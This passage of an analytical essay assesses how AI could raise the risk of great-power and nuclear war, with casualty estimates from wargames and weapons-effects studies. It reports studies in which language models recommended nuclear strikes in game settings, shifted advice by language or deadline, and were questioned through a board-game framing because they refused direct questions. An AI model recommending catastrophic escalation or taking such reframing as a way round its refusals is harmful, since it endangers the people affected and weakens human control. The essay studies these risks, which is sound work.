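These percentages are not probabilities of war, because every game began with two nuclear powers already in a severe crisis and the players had little to lose by escalating. If real governments had used nuclear weapons in 95% of such crises, the chance of avoiding nuclear use in three of them would have been about 1 in 8,000. The United States and the Soviet Union avoided it in several. Payne warns that this record is short and could partly reflect luck, but it is much better evidence about human leaders than a game between language models.

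### Later tests

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all released stronger models since Payne ran his games. Two studies from August 2026 come closest to replicating the games, but they used different methods and mostly different models.

Jensen and colleagues asked eight models to advise on 76 nuclear crises, varying the country each model advised and some of the wording. They asked every question five times. The test didn't reward escalation, and the models recommended using nuclear weapons in under 2% of their answers. They recommended nuclear threats in 8% to 22% of answers, depending on the model. GPT-5.2, one of the eight, escalated in all of Payne's deadline games but almost never recommended nuclear use in this test, where it had no game to win.

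The answers were also inconsistent. All five answers matched on only 43% of the questions, and on 24% a model recommended a nuclear option in some answers and a non-nuclear one in others. On average, the models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use 31% of the time when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. Some of that gap might reflect real differences in strategy. Jensen and colleagues did not ask human experts the same questions, so it is unclear whether the models were more or less aggressive than people would have been.

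Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, tested nine models in a scenario that made launching as attractive as possible. The models advised the only country with nuclear weapons on the last turn of a game. Launching guaranteed victory, and the enemy could not retaliate. Touchent presented the scenario as a board game because several models refused to answer direct questions about nuclear use. GPT-5.2 recommended launching in every English-language run. Claude Opus 4.6 did so in 90% of English runs when its side was losing, but never when its side was level or ahead.

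Language made a large difference to some models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of English runs and no Japanese runs when its side was already winning. An instruction to do all its reasoning in English raised the English rate to 93%. When it was told to reason in Japanese instead, with the rest of the prompt still in English, the rate was 37%.

The rate of nuclear use in these experiments ranges from nearly zero to 100%, depending on the model and the question, so the experiments cannot show how often an AI adviser would recommend a nuclear strike in a real crisis. But a staff officer could unknowingly change the advice by mentioning a deadline or writing in another language.

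### Whether leaders would listen

Al-Sibai's *Experts Concerned AI Is Going to Start a Nuclear War* reports that some deterrence experts fear leaders will depend on AI so heavily that they launch nuclear weapons when it recommends doing so. P. W. Singer, who writes about technology and war, thinks this will not happen. In AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026), he argues that politicians have far too much confidence in their own judgement to hand over the most important decision of their lives. Authoritarian leaders are even less likely to do so. In China, only the chairman of the Central Military Commission, who also leads the Communist Party, can order a launch.

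Singer also cites a study of more than 9,000 published requests by the Chinese military for AI projects, none of which involved nuclear decisions. A secret nuclear project might never appear in a published request, so this evidence is weaker than it seems, and weaker than his argument about politicians' motives.

He expects that humans will start any nuclear war, but he thinks AI makes one more likely. A race in which second place looks like total defeat makes every government feel less secure. Fake images have already misled leaders of nuclear-armed states. Governments find it harder to judge a rival's AI than to count its missiles. Opposing military systems may also meet for the first time in a real crisis, when nobody knows how they will interact.

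Singer is probably right that no president would launch nuclear weapons solely on an AI's recommendation. But a president might still read a summary that staff wrote with AI's help, without knowing what the summary left out. This is the practical danger of AI advice, and it is a form of the human misjudgement that worries Singer.

### Less time to decide

Leaders have traditionally had about 15 to 30 minutes to verify an incoming attack and choose a response. Singer says that hypersonic glide weapons could cut this to less than 10 minutes, and he attributes part of the problem to AI-enabled guidance. These weapons can steer around sensors and so get closer before anyone detects them, although they fly no faster than ordinary long-range missiles. With so little time, leaders tend to settle on the first idea proposed. In the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, some of the most dangerous American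 proposals came in the first days, and officials had time to reject them.

It is doubtful how much of this danger should be attributed to AI, because American engineers tested manoeuvring warheads decades before today's AI existed. Satellites can still see the rocket that launches a glide weapon, so the main loss is the time in which radar would have shown leaders where the weapon was going.

AI affects the pace of conventional war more directly. American forces struck more than 10,000 targets in the first four weeks of the 2026 war with Iran, according to Singer, or more than 350 a day. A campaign at that pace against Chinese missile bases would probably hit some launchers for missiles such as the DF-26, which can carry either nuclear or conventional warheads. Beijing would have to judge whether the United States was trying to destroy its nuclear forces while hundreds of new strikes arrived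 every day. If it wrongly concluded that it was, it might fire its nuclear weapons because it expected to lose them.

Commanders also have a reason to let machines make more decisions, because waiting for a person gives a faster enemy the advantage. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security told Rodriguez in a 2025 interview that competition could eventually push humans out of battlefield decisions altogether, though he expects this to take decades. AI could also give leaders more time by analysing sensor data in seconds instead of minutes, but this would help only if leaders used the extra time to think and their armed forces did not use it to move faster.

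### Finding submarines and mobile missiles

A government that trusts its second-strike force to survive an attack can hold off on using it, even in the middle of a war. AI might take away that confidence by picking out the faint sound of a submarine from years of ocean recordings, or by combining satellite images with intercepted signals to track missile trucks. An enemy that found enough of these submarines and trucks could destroy them before they launched their missiles. A government that feared this might put its forces on high alert, let junior commanders launch nuclear weapons, or strike first.

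Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, think that whether AGI can disarm a nuclear power matters more than who wins the AI race. If it cannot, the winner will not rule the world, because rivals could still destroy the winning country, though it might win more wars in third countries. If AGI can disarm a nuclear power, everyone is in danger whoever wins, because governments will take desperate measures to keep their ability to retaliate.

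The AI writer Leopold Aschenbrenner has claimed that superintelligent systems could find an enemy's nuclear weapons with sensors and disable them with billions of tiny drones. Goldstein and Salib reply that nuclear weapons are simple machines that nobody can hack over a network, and that physics limits how far away sensors could hear a submarine in rough water. They are more worried about cyberattacks on the systems that transmit launch orders.

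Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues that a large lead in AI could make a disarming attack possible for the first time since the late 1950s. The researchers Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, who discussed the question with 80,000 Hours, are more doubtful. They accept that AI could improve targeting but, in Rodriguez's summary, think physics and countermeasures would severely limit the gains. The analyst Edward Geist thinks AI may even help the side that is hiding more than the side that is searching, by making military deception more effective, according to Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*.

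The doubters have the better case about whether an attack would be safe, because an attacker would have to destroy nearly all of the other side's weapons. Suppose a country has 100 missile launchers and an attacker has the same independent chance of destroying each one.

| Chance of destroying each launcher | Average number that survive | Chance that none survives |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5 | 0.6% |
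| 99% | 1 | 37% |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 90% |

Even a remarkable improvement from 95% to 99% would leave an attacker facing a 63% chance of retaliation. The attacker also could not rehearse the attack, so it would not really know which of these figures applied. The calculation would be less reassuring if one failure could disable many launchers at once, as a successful cyberattack on launch orders might. It would also be less reassuring for China, whose warheads are mostly in storage.

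AI could raise the risk of nuclear war even if the threatened country doubts that a disarming attack would work, because that country may still worry that its enemy thinks otherwise. If Chinese officials saw even a 10% chance that American AI had located their submarines, they might take precautions that made a nuclear war more likely, although no sensible American president would attack on those odds. RAND researchers made a similar point in 2018. One of them told the World Economic Forum that AI might make people think they would lose if they hesitated, which could give them "itchier trigger fingers" even with humans formally in control.

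Building more submarines, decoys and launchers is a fairly safe precaution, but Goldstein and Salib describe much more dangerous ones. A government that feared the assassination of its leader could give more people the authority to launch. It could build a "dead hand" that fires automatically unless somebody keeps cancelling it. It could also threaten to cause a nuclear winter by setting off a hidden stockpile on its own territory, which no missile defence could stop. All three would raise the risk of an accidental or unauthorized launch. The Soviet Union built a partly automatic system, Perimeter, in the 1980s, so Singer may be too confident that governments will never delegate any of the decision to machines.

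China's fear of losing its second-strike force is probably the most serious of the four dangers in a war with the United States. The same AI that helps American forces hunt conventional missile launchers would help them find nuclear ones, and Chinese leaders would know it. They could come to see a nuclear first strike as a preventive attack that they could not postpone. A false alarm or bad advice would also be more dangerous if they already believed they were about to lose their deterrent.

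### What governments have agreed

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all but Israel and North Korea, have said in some form that humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, according to Jensen and colleagues. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping made this commitment together in November 2024. Singer thinks they agreed easily because neither would have considered handing the decision to AI. An American defence law for 2025 also calls for keeping a human involved in nuclear decisions.

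Donald Trump and Xi have since gone somewhat further. In September 2026 they agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). After they met in Shenzhen in November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). He added that superintelligence should not be "autonomous for major military actions" (Faisal, 2026, *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI*).

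Unlike the 2024 statement, this understanding covers conventional as well as nuclear war. But "involved" is weaker than "control", since an officer who approves a list of targets without reading it is involved in the decision but does not control it. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the understanding would work.

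Governments could keep all their pledges about human control and still use AI to analyse warnings, draft briefings, speed up conventional attacks and search for submarines, so better crisis communications may matter more than the pledges. If Chinese and American commanders can reach each other within minutes, they have a chance to expose a false alarm or explain a strike before anyone fires a nuclear weapon.

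## Deaths in a great-power war without nuclear weapons

Most published casualty estimates for a war between the United States and China are for a conflict over Taiwan. A military casualty is anyone killed, wounded, missing or captured, and usually only a minority of casualties are deaths, so these estimates are easy to misread as death tolls.

### Wargames of an invasion

The most detailed public estimate comes from *Wargaming a Chinese Invasion of Taiwan* (Cancian, Cancian and Heginbotham, 2023), published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington. In the war game, which CSIS ran 24 times, teams of players fought over a Chinese landing in 2026. Fixed rules determined the losses that resulted from the players' orders. For example, ships fired two defensive missiles at each incoming missile, and each defensive missile had a 70% chance of stopping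 it. Most runs covered about three weeks of fighting.

The base case used the assumptions that Cancian and colleagues thought most likely. China lost, and the United States suffered about 6,960 casualties, of whom about 3,200 died. These figures are inferred from the ships and aircraft lost, because the game tracked equipment rather than people. Taiwan's army had about 3,500 casualties and China had about 7,000 ashore, with a third killed in each case. Another 15,000 Chinese soldiers were lost when their ships sank.

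Cancian and colleagues assume that half of those 15,000 died. If the true share were a quarter or three quarters, Chinese deaths would be 3,750 lower or higher, a difference larger than total American deaths in the base case.

These figures add up to about 14,000 dead. The total excludes Japanese deaths, though Japan lost 26 ships and 112 aircraft on average, and the crews of Taiwan's navy, which lost every ship. It also excludes deaths from fighting in the South China Sea. Cancian and colleagues call their American numbers "a floor, not a ceiling". CSIS's *The First Battle of the Next War*, a web summary of the same study, says the United States and its allies lost tens of thousands of servicemembers. That is far more than the base-case death count, so it probably includes the wounded and some of the worse scenarios.

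In 19 runs with assumptions that favoured China, more Chinese troops got ashore, and casualties on the ground rose to an average of 17,000 for China and 22,000 for Taiwan. In one run, the United States stayed out and China conquered the island in 70 days, with about 51,000 soldiers killed in the ground fighting.

The assumption that a third of ground casualties die may be too high. The Dupuy Institute, which studies combat losses in past wars, puts the ratio of wounded to killed in modern combat at about four to one. If a fifth of casualties died instead of a third, the 70-day war would kill about 31,000 ground soldiers.

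### A war of several months

*If China Attacks Taiwan*, a report for the German Marshall Fund by Greitens, Cooper and colleagues (2025), gives a larger number that has circulated since the start of 2026. It considers a war of several months that ends in a Chinese withdrawal. China loses about 100,000 military personnel. The United States loses 5,000 military personnel and 1,000 civilians, and Japan loses 1,000 military personnel and 500 civilians. Taiwan has 50,000 military and 50,000 civilian casualties.

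Taipei Times (2026) presented the 100,000 figure as an estimate, but the researchers were given it as an assumption and asked to work out what such a war would do to China. One of them, Joel Wuthnow, takes the figure to mean deaths and adds several hundred thousand wounded, captured or missing.

| | Length of fighting | Chinese military | Taiwanese military | US military |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancian and colleagues, base case | About 2 to 3 weeks | 22,000 casualties, 9,800 of them killed | 3,500 casualties, 1,200 of them killed (army only) | 6,960 casualties, 3,200 of them killed |
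| Cancian and colleagues, Taiwan alone | 70 days | 70,000 casualties, 23,100 of them killed (ground combat only) | 85,000 casualties, 28,000 of them killed (army only) | None |
| Greitens and colleagues (assumed) | Several months | 100,000 killed | 50,000 casualties | 5,000 lost |

If every Taiwanese casualty in the last row is a death, that war kills about 207,000 people, including civilians. If only a fifth are deaths, it kills about 127,000.

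The Chinese figure looks high for a war in which the United States intervenes early. In the CSIS base case, only about 37,000 Chinese troops landed before American, Japanese and Taiwanese missiles destroyed at least 90% of the large amphibious ships. Without those ships, China could hardly land enough soldiers to lose several hundred thousand on Taiwan. The CSIS run without American forces came closest to a ground war of that size.

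Real wars often last much longer than wargames. 80,000 Hours' *Great power conflict* cites an estimate of one million killed or wounded since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Cancian and colleagues put American deaths at about 140 a day, which would come to 51,000 over a year. The American rate would probably fall as both sides ran out of ships, aircraft and missiles, but the heaviest ground fighting would come after the three weeks covered by the wargame.

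### Blockade, power and trade

China could also blockade Taiwan instead of invading. *Lights Out?* (Cancian 2025) reports on 26 CSIS war games about such a blockade, set in 2028. Nearly all the scenarios caused casualties, and even those with less escalation had thousands. Players could escalate freely in five games, and two of those ended in a general war, with American missiles hitting mainland China and Chinese missiles hitting Guam and Japan.

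Taiwan imports almost all of its fuel. In the games, its natural gas ran out in about 10 days, and without new shipments its coal lasted seven weeks and its oil lasted 20. According to CSIS's *Report Launch* (2025), if nothing gets through, electricity production falls to 20% of normal by the ninth week, enough only for emergency services. Food was not a problem. Escorted convoys could restore the power supply, but in one 20-week game the United States and Taiwan lost over a hundred merchant ships doing so.

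Bombing could cut the power much faster. In the CSIS model, each ton of bombs removes 8.2 megawatts of generating capacity, and Taiwan can repair 1,738 megawatts a week, 3% of the total. About 210 tons a week would offset all repairs, and 7,000 tons dropped quickly would black out the island. If Taiwan hardened its grid, each ton would do half the damage and repairs would go twice as fast, so China would need about 850 tons a week to offset them.

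The military casualty figures exclude people who die because hospitals, pumps and refrigerators stop working. Puerto Rico after Hurricane Maria in 2017 is a rough comparison. Much of the island lacked power for months, and researchers at George Washington University estimated 2,975 excess deaths over about half a year in a population of roughly 3.3 million. At the same rate, about 21,000 of Taiwan's 23 million people would die, more than the number of soldiers killed in the CSIS base case. The storm itself caused some of the Puerto Rican deaths, but Puerto Rico also received outside help that a blockaded island under attack might not get.

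Deaths from the loss of trade are much harder to estimate. Cancian notes that shipping contracts commonly end insurance in the affected area if any two of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council go to war, so merchant ships would stay away even if nobody attacked them. Greitens and colleagues cite estimates of economic damage from $2 trillion for a limited conflict to about $10 trillion. Some of that loss would fall on poor countries that import food, fuel and fertilizer, and people there would die as a result, but any estimate of how many would be a guess.

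### What past wars suggest

Wargames describe one kind of war in detail, while statisticians use all recorded wars to estimate how often a war of a given size occurs. War sizes follow a heavy-tailed distribution: most wars are fairly small, but a few are so large that they account for most of the deaths. This makes the average death toll unstable. Adding one war with 20 million deaths to a record of 95 wars would raise the average by about 200,000, many times the toll of a typical war.

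Aaron Clauset analysed 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003 in *Trends and Fluctuations in the Severity of Interstate Wars* (2018). For wars with more than about 7,000 battle deaths, his best fit implies that wars ten times as large are only about 3.4 times as rare. If that pattern continued without limit, the average death toll would be infinite. There must be a limit, because a war cannot kill more people than are alive, but the average depends heavily on where that limit is.

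The table below takes wars that kill at least 10,000 people and varies both the limit and how quickly larger wars become rare.

| Wars ten times as large are | Chance of at least 10 million deaths | Average toll if the limit is 100 million | Average toll if the limit is 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.4 times as rare | 2.5% | 1.6 million | 4.7 million |
| 5 times as rare | 0.8% | 510,000 | 1.0 million |
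| 10 times as rare | 0.1% | 100,000 | 130,000 |

The median death toll in this example falls only from 37,000 in the first row to 20,000 in the last, while the mean changes by a factor of up to 36. A few dozen wars are not enough to determine which row is right, because so few of them are very large.

Pasquale Cirillo and Nassim Taleb, in *On the Statistical Properties and Tail Risk of Violent Conflicts* (2016), analyzed about two thousand years of wars, on the assumption that no war could kill more than the world's population. They concluded that the true average death toll is considerably higher than the average for recorded wars, because the record is too short to contain the worst possible cases. Many of the older death tolls are unreliable, but the conclusion held when they varied the figures.

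In *Only the Dead* (2019), Bear Braumoeller calculated that once a war passes 1,000 battle deaths, it has about a 2% chance of becoming as devastating to the combatants as the First World War, and about a 1% chance of becoming more devastating than any international war of the past two centuries. He found no evidence that wars had become less likely to escalate.

It is doubtful how far this applies to the United States and China. Most of the wars in Clauset's record involved smaller states, and a war between great powers would start with much larger forces. But fear of nuclear weapons would give both sides a strong reason to stop that earlier combatants lacked. A war on course to kill tens of millions would probably end or turn nuclear before it reached that toll. Extremely high death tolls are therefore likely to be rarer in purely conventional wars between such powers than in the historical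 record, though nobody can measure how much rarer.

The world wars give a simple check on the upper end. According to 80,000 Hours, 66 million people died in the Second World War, or nearly 3% of a world population of about 2.3 billion. The same share of today's 8.3 billion would be about 240 million. The First World War killed perhaps 17 million out of 1.8 billion, which would be nearly 80 million today.

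Both figures are probably far too high for a conventional war between the United States and China. Most of the dead in the Second World War were civilians, many of whom died from occupation, famine and genocide, and neither country could occupy the other across the Pacific. These numbers would be realistic only if the war lasted several years and drew in other large countries. 80,000 Hours expects the next great-power war to cause fewer than a million casualties, with some chance of far more.

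### Whether AI would raise the toll

80,000 Hours suggests that AI could increase the speed and scale of war. This is conjecture, and recent wars support only parts of it.

Drones are the best-documented case. Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute estimated in early 2025 that small drones accounted for 60% to 70% of the Russian equipment damaged or destroyed in Ukraine. People steered most of those drones by video, so the estimate reflects the effect of cheap drones more than that of AI. AI mainly guides a drone over the last stretch when jamming cuts the pilot's signal. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies reported in 2025 that this could raise the hit rate from 10–20% to 70–80%.

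A war will not necessarily kill more people if each drone scores more hits, because soldiers spread out when weapons become deadlier. The Dupuy Institute expects future battlefields to be less densely occupied. Spreading out protects soldiers on land better than it would protect a Chinese invasion force, which would have to cross the Taiwan Strait packed into ships.

More precise weapons do not reliably protect civilians. UN monitors found that short-range drones caused more civilian casualties in Ukraine in January 2025 than any other weapon, although their operators could usually see what they were hitting.

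Faster targeting has the clearest link to civilian deaths. In 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 reported, citing intelligence officers, that an Israeli system called Lavender had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. According to the report, officers sometimes spent about 20 seconds on each person before approving a strike, and early in the war commanders accepted 15 or 20 civilian deaths for one junior militant. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants. If the report is right, AI supplied targets faster than people could have, but the high death toll also depended on how many civilian deaths commanders would accept. The American campaign against Iran in 2026 was similarly fast, and one of its strikes killed about 120 children at a school in Minab.

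In a war over Taiwan, the number of targets might matter less, because both sides would run out of missiles first. In every run of the CSIS base case, American forces used up all of their roughly 450 long-range anti-ship missiles within a week, so finding more ships would not have let them sink many more with those missiles. AI would raise the death toll more by making cheap weapons accurate enough to replace the expensive ones than by finding targets, because both sides could then keep firing.

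AI could help the defence as much as the attack. Under the CSIS rules, two defensive missiles, each with a 70% chance of stopping an incoming missile, let through 9% of attacks, or 18 out of 200. If AI raised the chance to 80%, eight would get through. If AI instead helped attacking missiles evade and lowered the chance to 60%, 32 would get through.

Deadlier weapons can also shorten a war. Cancian and colleagues ran two games with assumptions that favoured the defenders, including weaker missile defences on ships. The Chinese fleet suffered heavy damage within three days, and few troops landed. Losses were lower on every side than in the base case, with about 3,000 Chinese casualties on the ground instead of 7,000. Crewless ships and aircraft could lower military deaths further, since most Americans who died in these games would have been on ships or at air bases.

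In the same study, Cancian and colleagues treat cyberattacks as useful but not decisive, which they say fits experience in Ukraine. In their game, an American attack could cut the power to some Chinese ports and reduce the number of troops they shipped by 20% for one turn, but could not black out eastern China. They made this judgement in 2023 using unclassified information, and AI may already have made cyberattacks more powerful than they assumed. An attack that kept a large city's power and water off for weeks could kill more people than the fighting at sea, and nearly all of the dead would be civilians.

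## Deaths from blast, fire and radiation

To estimate direct deaths, analysts choose the targets and the yield and burst height of each warhead, then draw concentric rings on a map around each explosion. They multiply the number of people living in each ring by that ring's death rate, then add deaths from fallout for warheads that explode at or near the ground. Published totals for a large nuclear war differ severalfold, mainly because analysts make different assumptions about what the attackers would target and how far fires would spread.

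### One warhead over one city

The circles usually mark blast pressure above normal air pressure, in pounds per square inch (psi). At 10 psi, most buildings collapse. *Chinese Nuclear Forces and U.S. Nuclear War Planning* (Kristensen, Norris and McKinzie, 2006) gives the 10-psi circle a radius of 0.98 kilometres for the Hiroshima explosion. For a four-megaton Chinese warhead, with 267 times the yield, it gives a radius of 6.2 kilometres, close to the 6.3 kilometres predicted by the cube-root rule.

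Suppose a 100-kiloton warhead explodes high above a city with 10,000 people per square kilometre. Its death rates can be estimated from early American figures for Hiroshima, where about 86% of people within 1 kilometre died, 27% of those between 1 and 2.5 kilometres away, and 2% of those between 2.5 and 5 kilometres away. The warhead has 6.67 times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb, so each of these distances is multiplied by 1.88, the cube root of 6.67.

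| Distance from the point below the explosion | Area | People | Death rate | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1.9 km | 11.1 km² | 111,000 | 86% | 95,000 |
| 1.9 to 4.7 km | 58.4 km² | 584,000 | 27% | 158,000 |
| 4.7 to 9.4 km | 208.6 km² | 2,086,000 | 2% | 42,000 |
| Total | 278.1 km² | 2,781,000 | | 295,000 |

More than half of the deaths are in the middle ring, where most people survive. The death rates may be too low, because the early estimate of deaths at Hiroshima was about 68,000, and later estimates of deaths by the end of 1945 are around twice that. Real cities are also less densely populated towards the edge, so an analyst would use a population map instead of a single density.

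### Pressure or fire

The table assumes that the death rate depends on blast pressure, as almost all American government estimates did until at least the 1980s. But a nuclear explosion also starts fires, and as yield increases, the area exposed to dangerous heat grows faster than the area exposed to dangerous pressure. According to figures from Kristensen and his co-authors, a four-megaton warhead would expose 40 times as much area to a pressure of at least 10 psi as the Hiroshima bomb did, and more than 200 times as much area to enough heat to set a city alight.

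At Hiroshima, small fires began to merge about 20 minutes after the explosion. They grew into a firestorm, a single mass fire that draws in strong winds from all sides, and burned up to 13 square kilometres. *Rapidly expanding nuclear arsenals in Pakistan and India* (Toon, Bardeen and colleagues, 2019) assumes that burned area is proportional to yield, so a 100-kiloton warhead would burn about 87 square kilometres.

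If the range of deaths grows with yield in the same way as the range of fire, the width of the circles in the example increases with the square root of the yield. The circles are then 2.58 times as wide as at Hiroshima, instead of 1.88 times. The three rings contain 180,000, 297,000 and 79,000 deaths, or 556,000 in total, nearly twice as many as before. For a one-megaton warhead, this method would give four times as many deaths as the earlier one.

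Fire also raises the ratio of deaths to injuries, because injured people who cannot leave a burning district die there. German and American reviews of Second World War bombing found many more deaths per injury in fire raids than in high-explosive raids.

*The Effects of Nuclear War* (1979), by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, explains that fire damage depends on the weather and on how houses are built, so military planners who want to be certain of destroying a target count only the blast. Leaving out fire is sensible for that purpose, but it makes the estimated death toll too low.

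Scaling up from Hiroshima also has weaknesses. Toon and colleagues report that firestorms formed in the Second World War where there was plenty of fuel, winds were light, and half of the buildings in an area were burning at once. The Nagasaki bomb had a higher yield than the Hiroshima bomb but destroyed a smaller area, probably because it exploded over a valley. Von Hippel and Lisowski (2023) also note in *Humanitarian Impacts of Nuclear Weapons Use in Northeast Asia* that nobody knows what a firestorm would look like among modern tall buildings.

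For a 100-kiloton warhead, the true figure is probably between the two results in the example. Estimates that ignore fire are least reliable for the largest warheads.

Population density can matter more than the choice of method. Toon and colleagues calculate that a 100-kiloton airburst over the most densely populated part of urban Pakistan would kill about two million people and injure another 1.5 million.

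### Fallout

A 100-kiloton warhead that explodes more than about 350 metres up produces little local fallout, because the fireball does not touch the ground. Its radioactive particles are so light that they stay in the air for days or weeks and become less radioactive before they land. Fallout from an explosion near the ground is heavier and starts landing while it is still very dangerous.

A radiation dose of about 450 rem over two days kills roughly half of the people who receive it, and a dose above 600 rem kills most. Fallout radiation drops to about 1% of its initial strength within two days, so people can greatly improve their chances of survival by staying indoors for that time.

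Kristensen and his co-authors modelled an American attack on 20 silos in Henan province, central China, with a 455-kiloton ground burst on each. Those silos held every Chinese missile that could reach the continental United States in 2006. Fallout caused more than 98% of the casualties and reached hazardous levels more than 1,000 kilometres downwind. If everyone stayed in the open, there would be 18 million casualties, including about 12 million deaths. Sheltering everyone inside buildings would reduce this to 4.7 million casualties, including fewer than one million deaths.

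As a compromise between the two cases, the study reports 3.5 million dead and 7.7 million injured. But the average of 12 million and just under one million is about 6.5 million, so the study's own death rates imply a much higher toll. By either figure, an attack that disarmed China perfectly would have killed millions of civilians, and AI might one day make this kind of attack more tempting.

The death toll from nuclear weapons depends heavily on where they explode. Von Hippel and Lisowski modelled a war over Taiwan that included eight 50-kiloton ground bursts at missile sites in the deserts of western China, and fallout from these bursts killed between 400 and 19,000 people. They also modelled terrorists exploding a single 10-kiloton bomb at ground level in central Tokyo. Blast, heat and the first burst of radiation kill about 220,000 people within a year, and fallout could kill as many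 as 1.6 million more if the wind carries it over the east of the city and people do not take shelter. In that case, the bomb could kill nearly as many people as the whole Taiwan war they modelled.

Fallout also causes cancers for decades. The Office of Technology Assessment expected millions of cancer deaths in the 40 years after a large nuclear war. In the countries under attack, these would be few compared with the immediate deaths, but they would make up a larger share of deaths elsewhere.

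### A US–China exchange

No published estimate of deaths in a US–China nuclear exchange appears to use China's present arsenal. The most detailed calculation is still from 2006, when China had about 20 missiles that could reach the continental United States. China now has about 620 warheads, many of them on newer missiles.

In that study, China explodes one four-megaton warhead over each of 20 populous American cities. Between 15.8 and 26.1 million people die, and total casualties are about 41 million. With 250-kiloton warheads, the same attack kills three to six million people. The Federation of American Scientists' *New Report*, which announced the study, put casualties at up to 40 million Americans and 11 million Chinese, including the injured.

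Casualties rise more slowly than the number of warheads. When Kristensen and his co-authors added 55 warheads of 250 kilotons to the 20 large ones, casualties rose from about 41 million to somewhat more than 50 million. The first 20 had already hit the largest cities, so the rest fell on smaller ones such as Memphis and Tucson. A Chinese arsenal many times larger than in 2006 would therefore not kill many times more Americans, especially since the newer warheads are smaller.

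The newest calculation is von Hippel and Lisowski's model of a war over Taiwan. China begins with five 250-kiloton explosions at American bases in Japan and Guam, the United States strikes Chinese missile sites with 10 smaller weapons, and both sides then use nine larger ones against bases in four countries. The first 15 explosions kill about 570,000 people, and the last nine raise the total to 2.6 million. Two dozen explosions are too few for a US–China exchange in the sense used here, and von Hippel and Lisowski note that they stopped the war short of an all-out exchange. The result is still useful for estimating deaths in a smaller war in which both governments try to hit only military targets.

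Press reports of a 2024 wargame by CSIS and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology disagree about the toll. Fang (2024), in *China, US Could Go to Nuclear War Over Chinese Invasion of Taiwan*, reports that a nuclear war over Taiwan could cause hundreds of millions of casualties. The Free Press Journal's *US Nuclear Expansion Unlikely To Deter China* reports millions, in the three of 15 games in which both countries destroyed each other's cities. Neither figure is much help, because neither report explains the calculation.

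As a rough guess, a nuclear exchange between the United States and China could kill more than 100 million people if the United States used several hundred warheads against cities. Toon and colleagues estimate that 150 warheads of 100 kilotons each would kill about 80 to 95 million people if used on Indian cities. China has about as many people as India and nearly as many cities with more than 100,000 inhabitants, so a similar attack on China could kill tens of millions. China's retaliation might kill ten million or more Americans. An exchange aimed only at silos and bases would probably kill far fewer people, although fallout from hundreds of ground bursts could still kill millions.

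### India and Pakistan, Russia and the United States

Toon and colleagues chose India and Pakistan because both have growing arsenals and very dense cities. In their scenario for 2025, Pakistan explodes 150 warheads over Indian urban areas and India 100 over Pakistani ones, all as airbursts. About 50 million people die if each warhead has a yield of 15 kilotons, almost 100 million at 50 kilotons, and about 125 million at 100 kilotons. These totals exclude deaths from fallout and from another 85 weapons that explode outside cities. Neither country is among the three great powers, but the scenario shows how many people a few hundred fairly small warheads could kill.

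The Office of Technology Assessment collected US government calculations of deaths in a general nuclear war. In these calculations, a large attack on US military and economic targets would kill 70 to 160 million Americans within 30 days. Such an attack on the Soviet Union would kill 20% to 40% of its population, or roughly 50 to 105 million people. The ranges are wide mainly because agencies made different assumptions about where people would be and how well they would shelter.

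Government estimates from that period should be read with some caution. Physics Today's *An assessment of the effects of nuclear war* recounts that the Office of Technology Assessment had earlier found that surprisingly low Pentagon estimates for a limited nuclear war depended on unreasonable assumptions. Burr (2023) describes a very high official estimate, from a 1961 report in which the Joint Chiefs of Staff estimated that a full American attack would kill 212 million people, including people in China and 108 million of the Soviet Union's 217 million people.

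Princeton researchers released *Plan A* (Glaser, 2022), a simulation of a modern US–Russian war, as a video in 2019. Its immediate toll is 34.1 million dead and 57.4 million injured. In the simulation, a conventional war in Europe turns nuclear, each side attacks the other's nuclear forces, and then both attack cities. According to Business Insider, each side fires five to ten warheads at each of the other's 30 largest cities in the last phase, or 300 to 600 warheads in total. The simulation counts only acute deaths from the explosions and leaves out fallout, according to YubaNet. Glaser told Princeton Alumni Weekly that it was not a forecast or the most likely scenario.

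Luisa Rodriguez's *How many people would be killed as a direct result* (Rethink Priorities, 2019) combines expert surveys, forecasts and research on weapons effects in one model, which averages over wars that spare cities and wars that do not. She first estimated 35 million direct deaths in a US–Russian nuclear exchange. After other researchers commented on the model, she raised this to 51 million, with a 90% interval of 30 to 75 million, in *Updated estimates of the severity of a nuclear war*. The average rose to 88 million when she assumed that attacks on cities and escalation were more likely.

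The table lists injuries where a comparable figure is available.

| Study | Scenario | Nuclear explosions | Deaths | Injuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| von Hippel and Lisowski | Russia attacks US bases and ships near Japan, and the US retaliates | 8 | 290,000 | — |
| von Hippel and Lisowski | War over Taiwan, military targets | 24 | 2.6 million | — |
| Kristensen and colleagues (2006) | US attack on Chinese silos | 20 of 455 kt | 3.5 million | 7.7 million |
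| Kristensen and colleagues (2006) | Chinese attack on US cities | 20 of 250 kt | 3–6 million | 6–9 million |
| Kristensen and colleagues (2006) | Chinese attack on US cities | 20 of 4 Mt | 16–26 million | 15–25 million |
| Toon and colleagues | India and Pakistan, urban targets | 250 of 15–100 kt | 50–125 million | — |
| Office of Technology Assessment | Attacks on nuclear forces only | Not fixed | Up to 20 million American, over 10 million Soviet | — |
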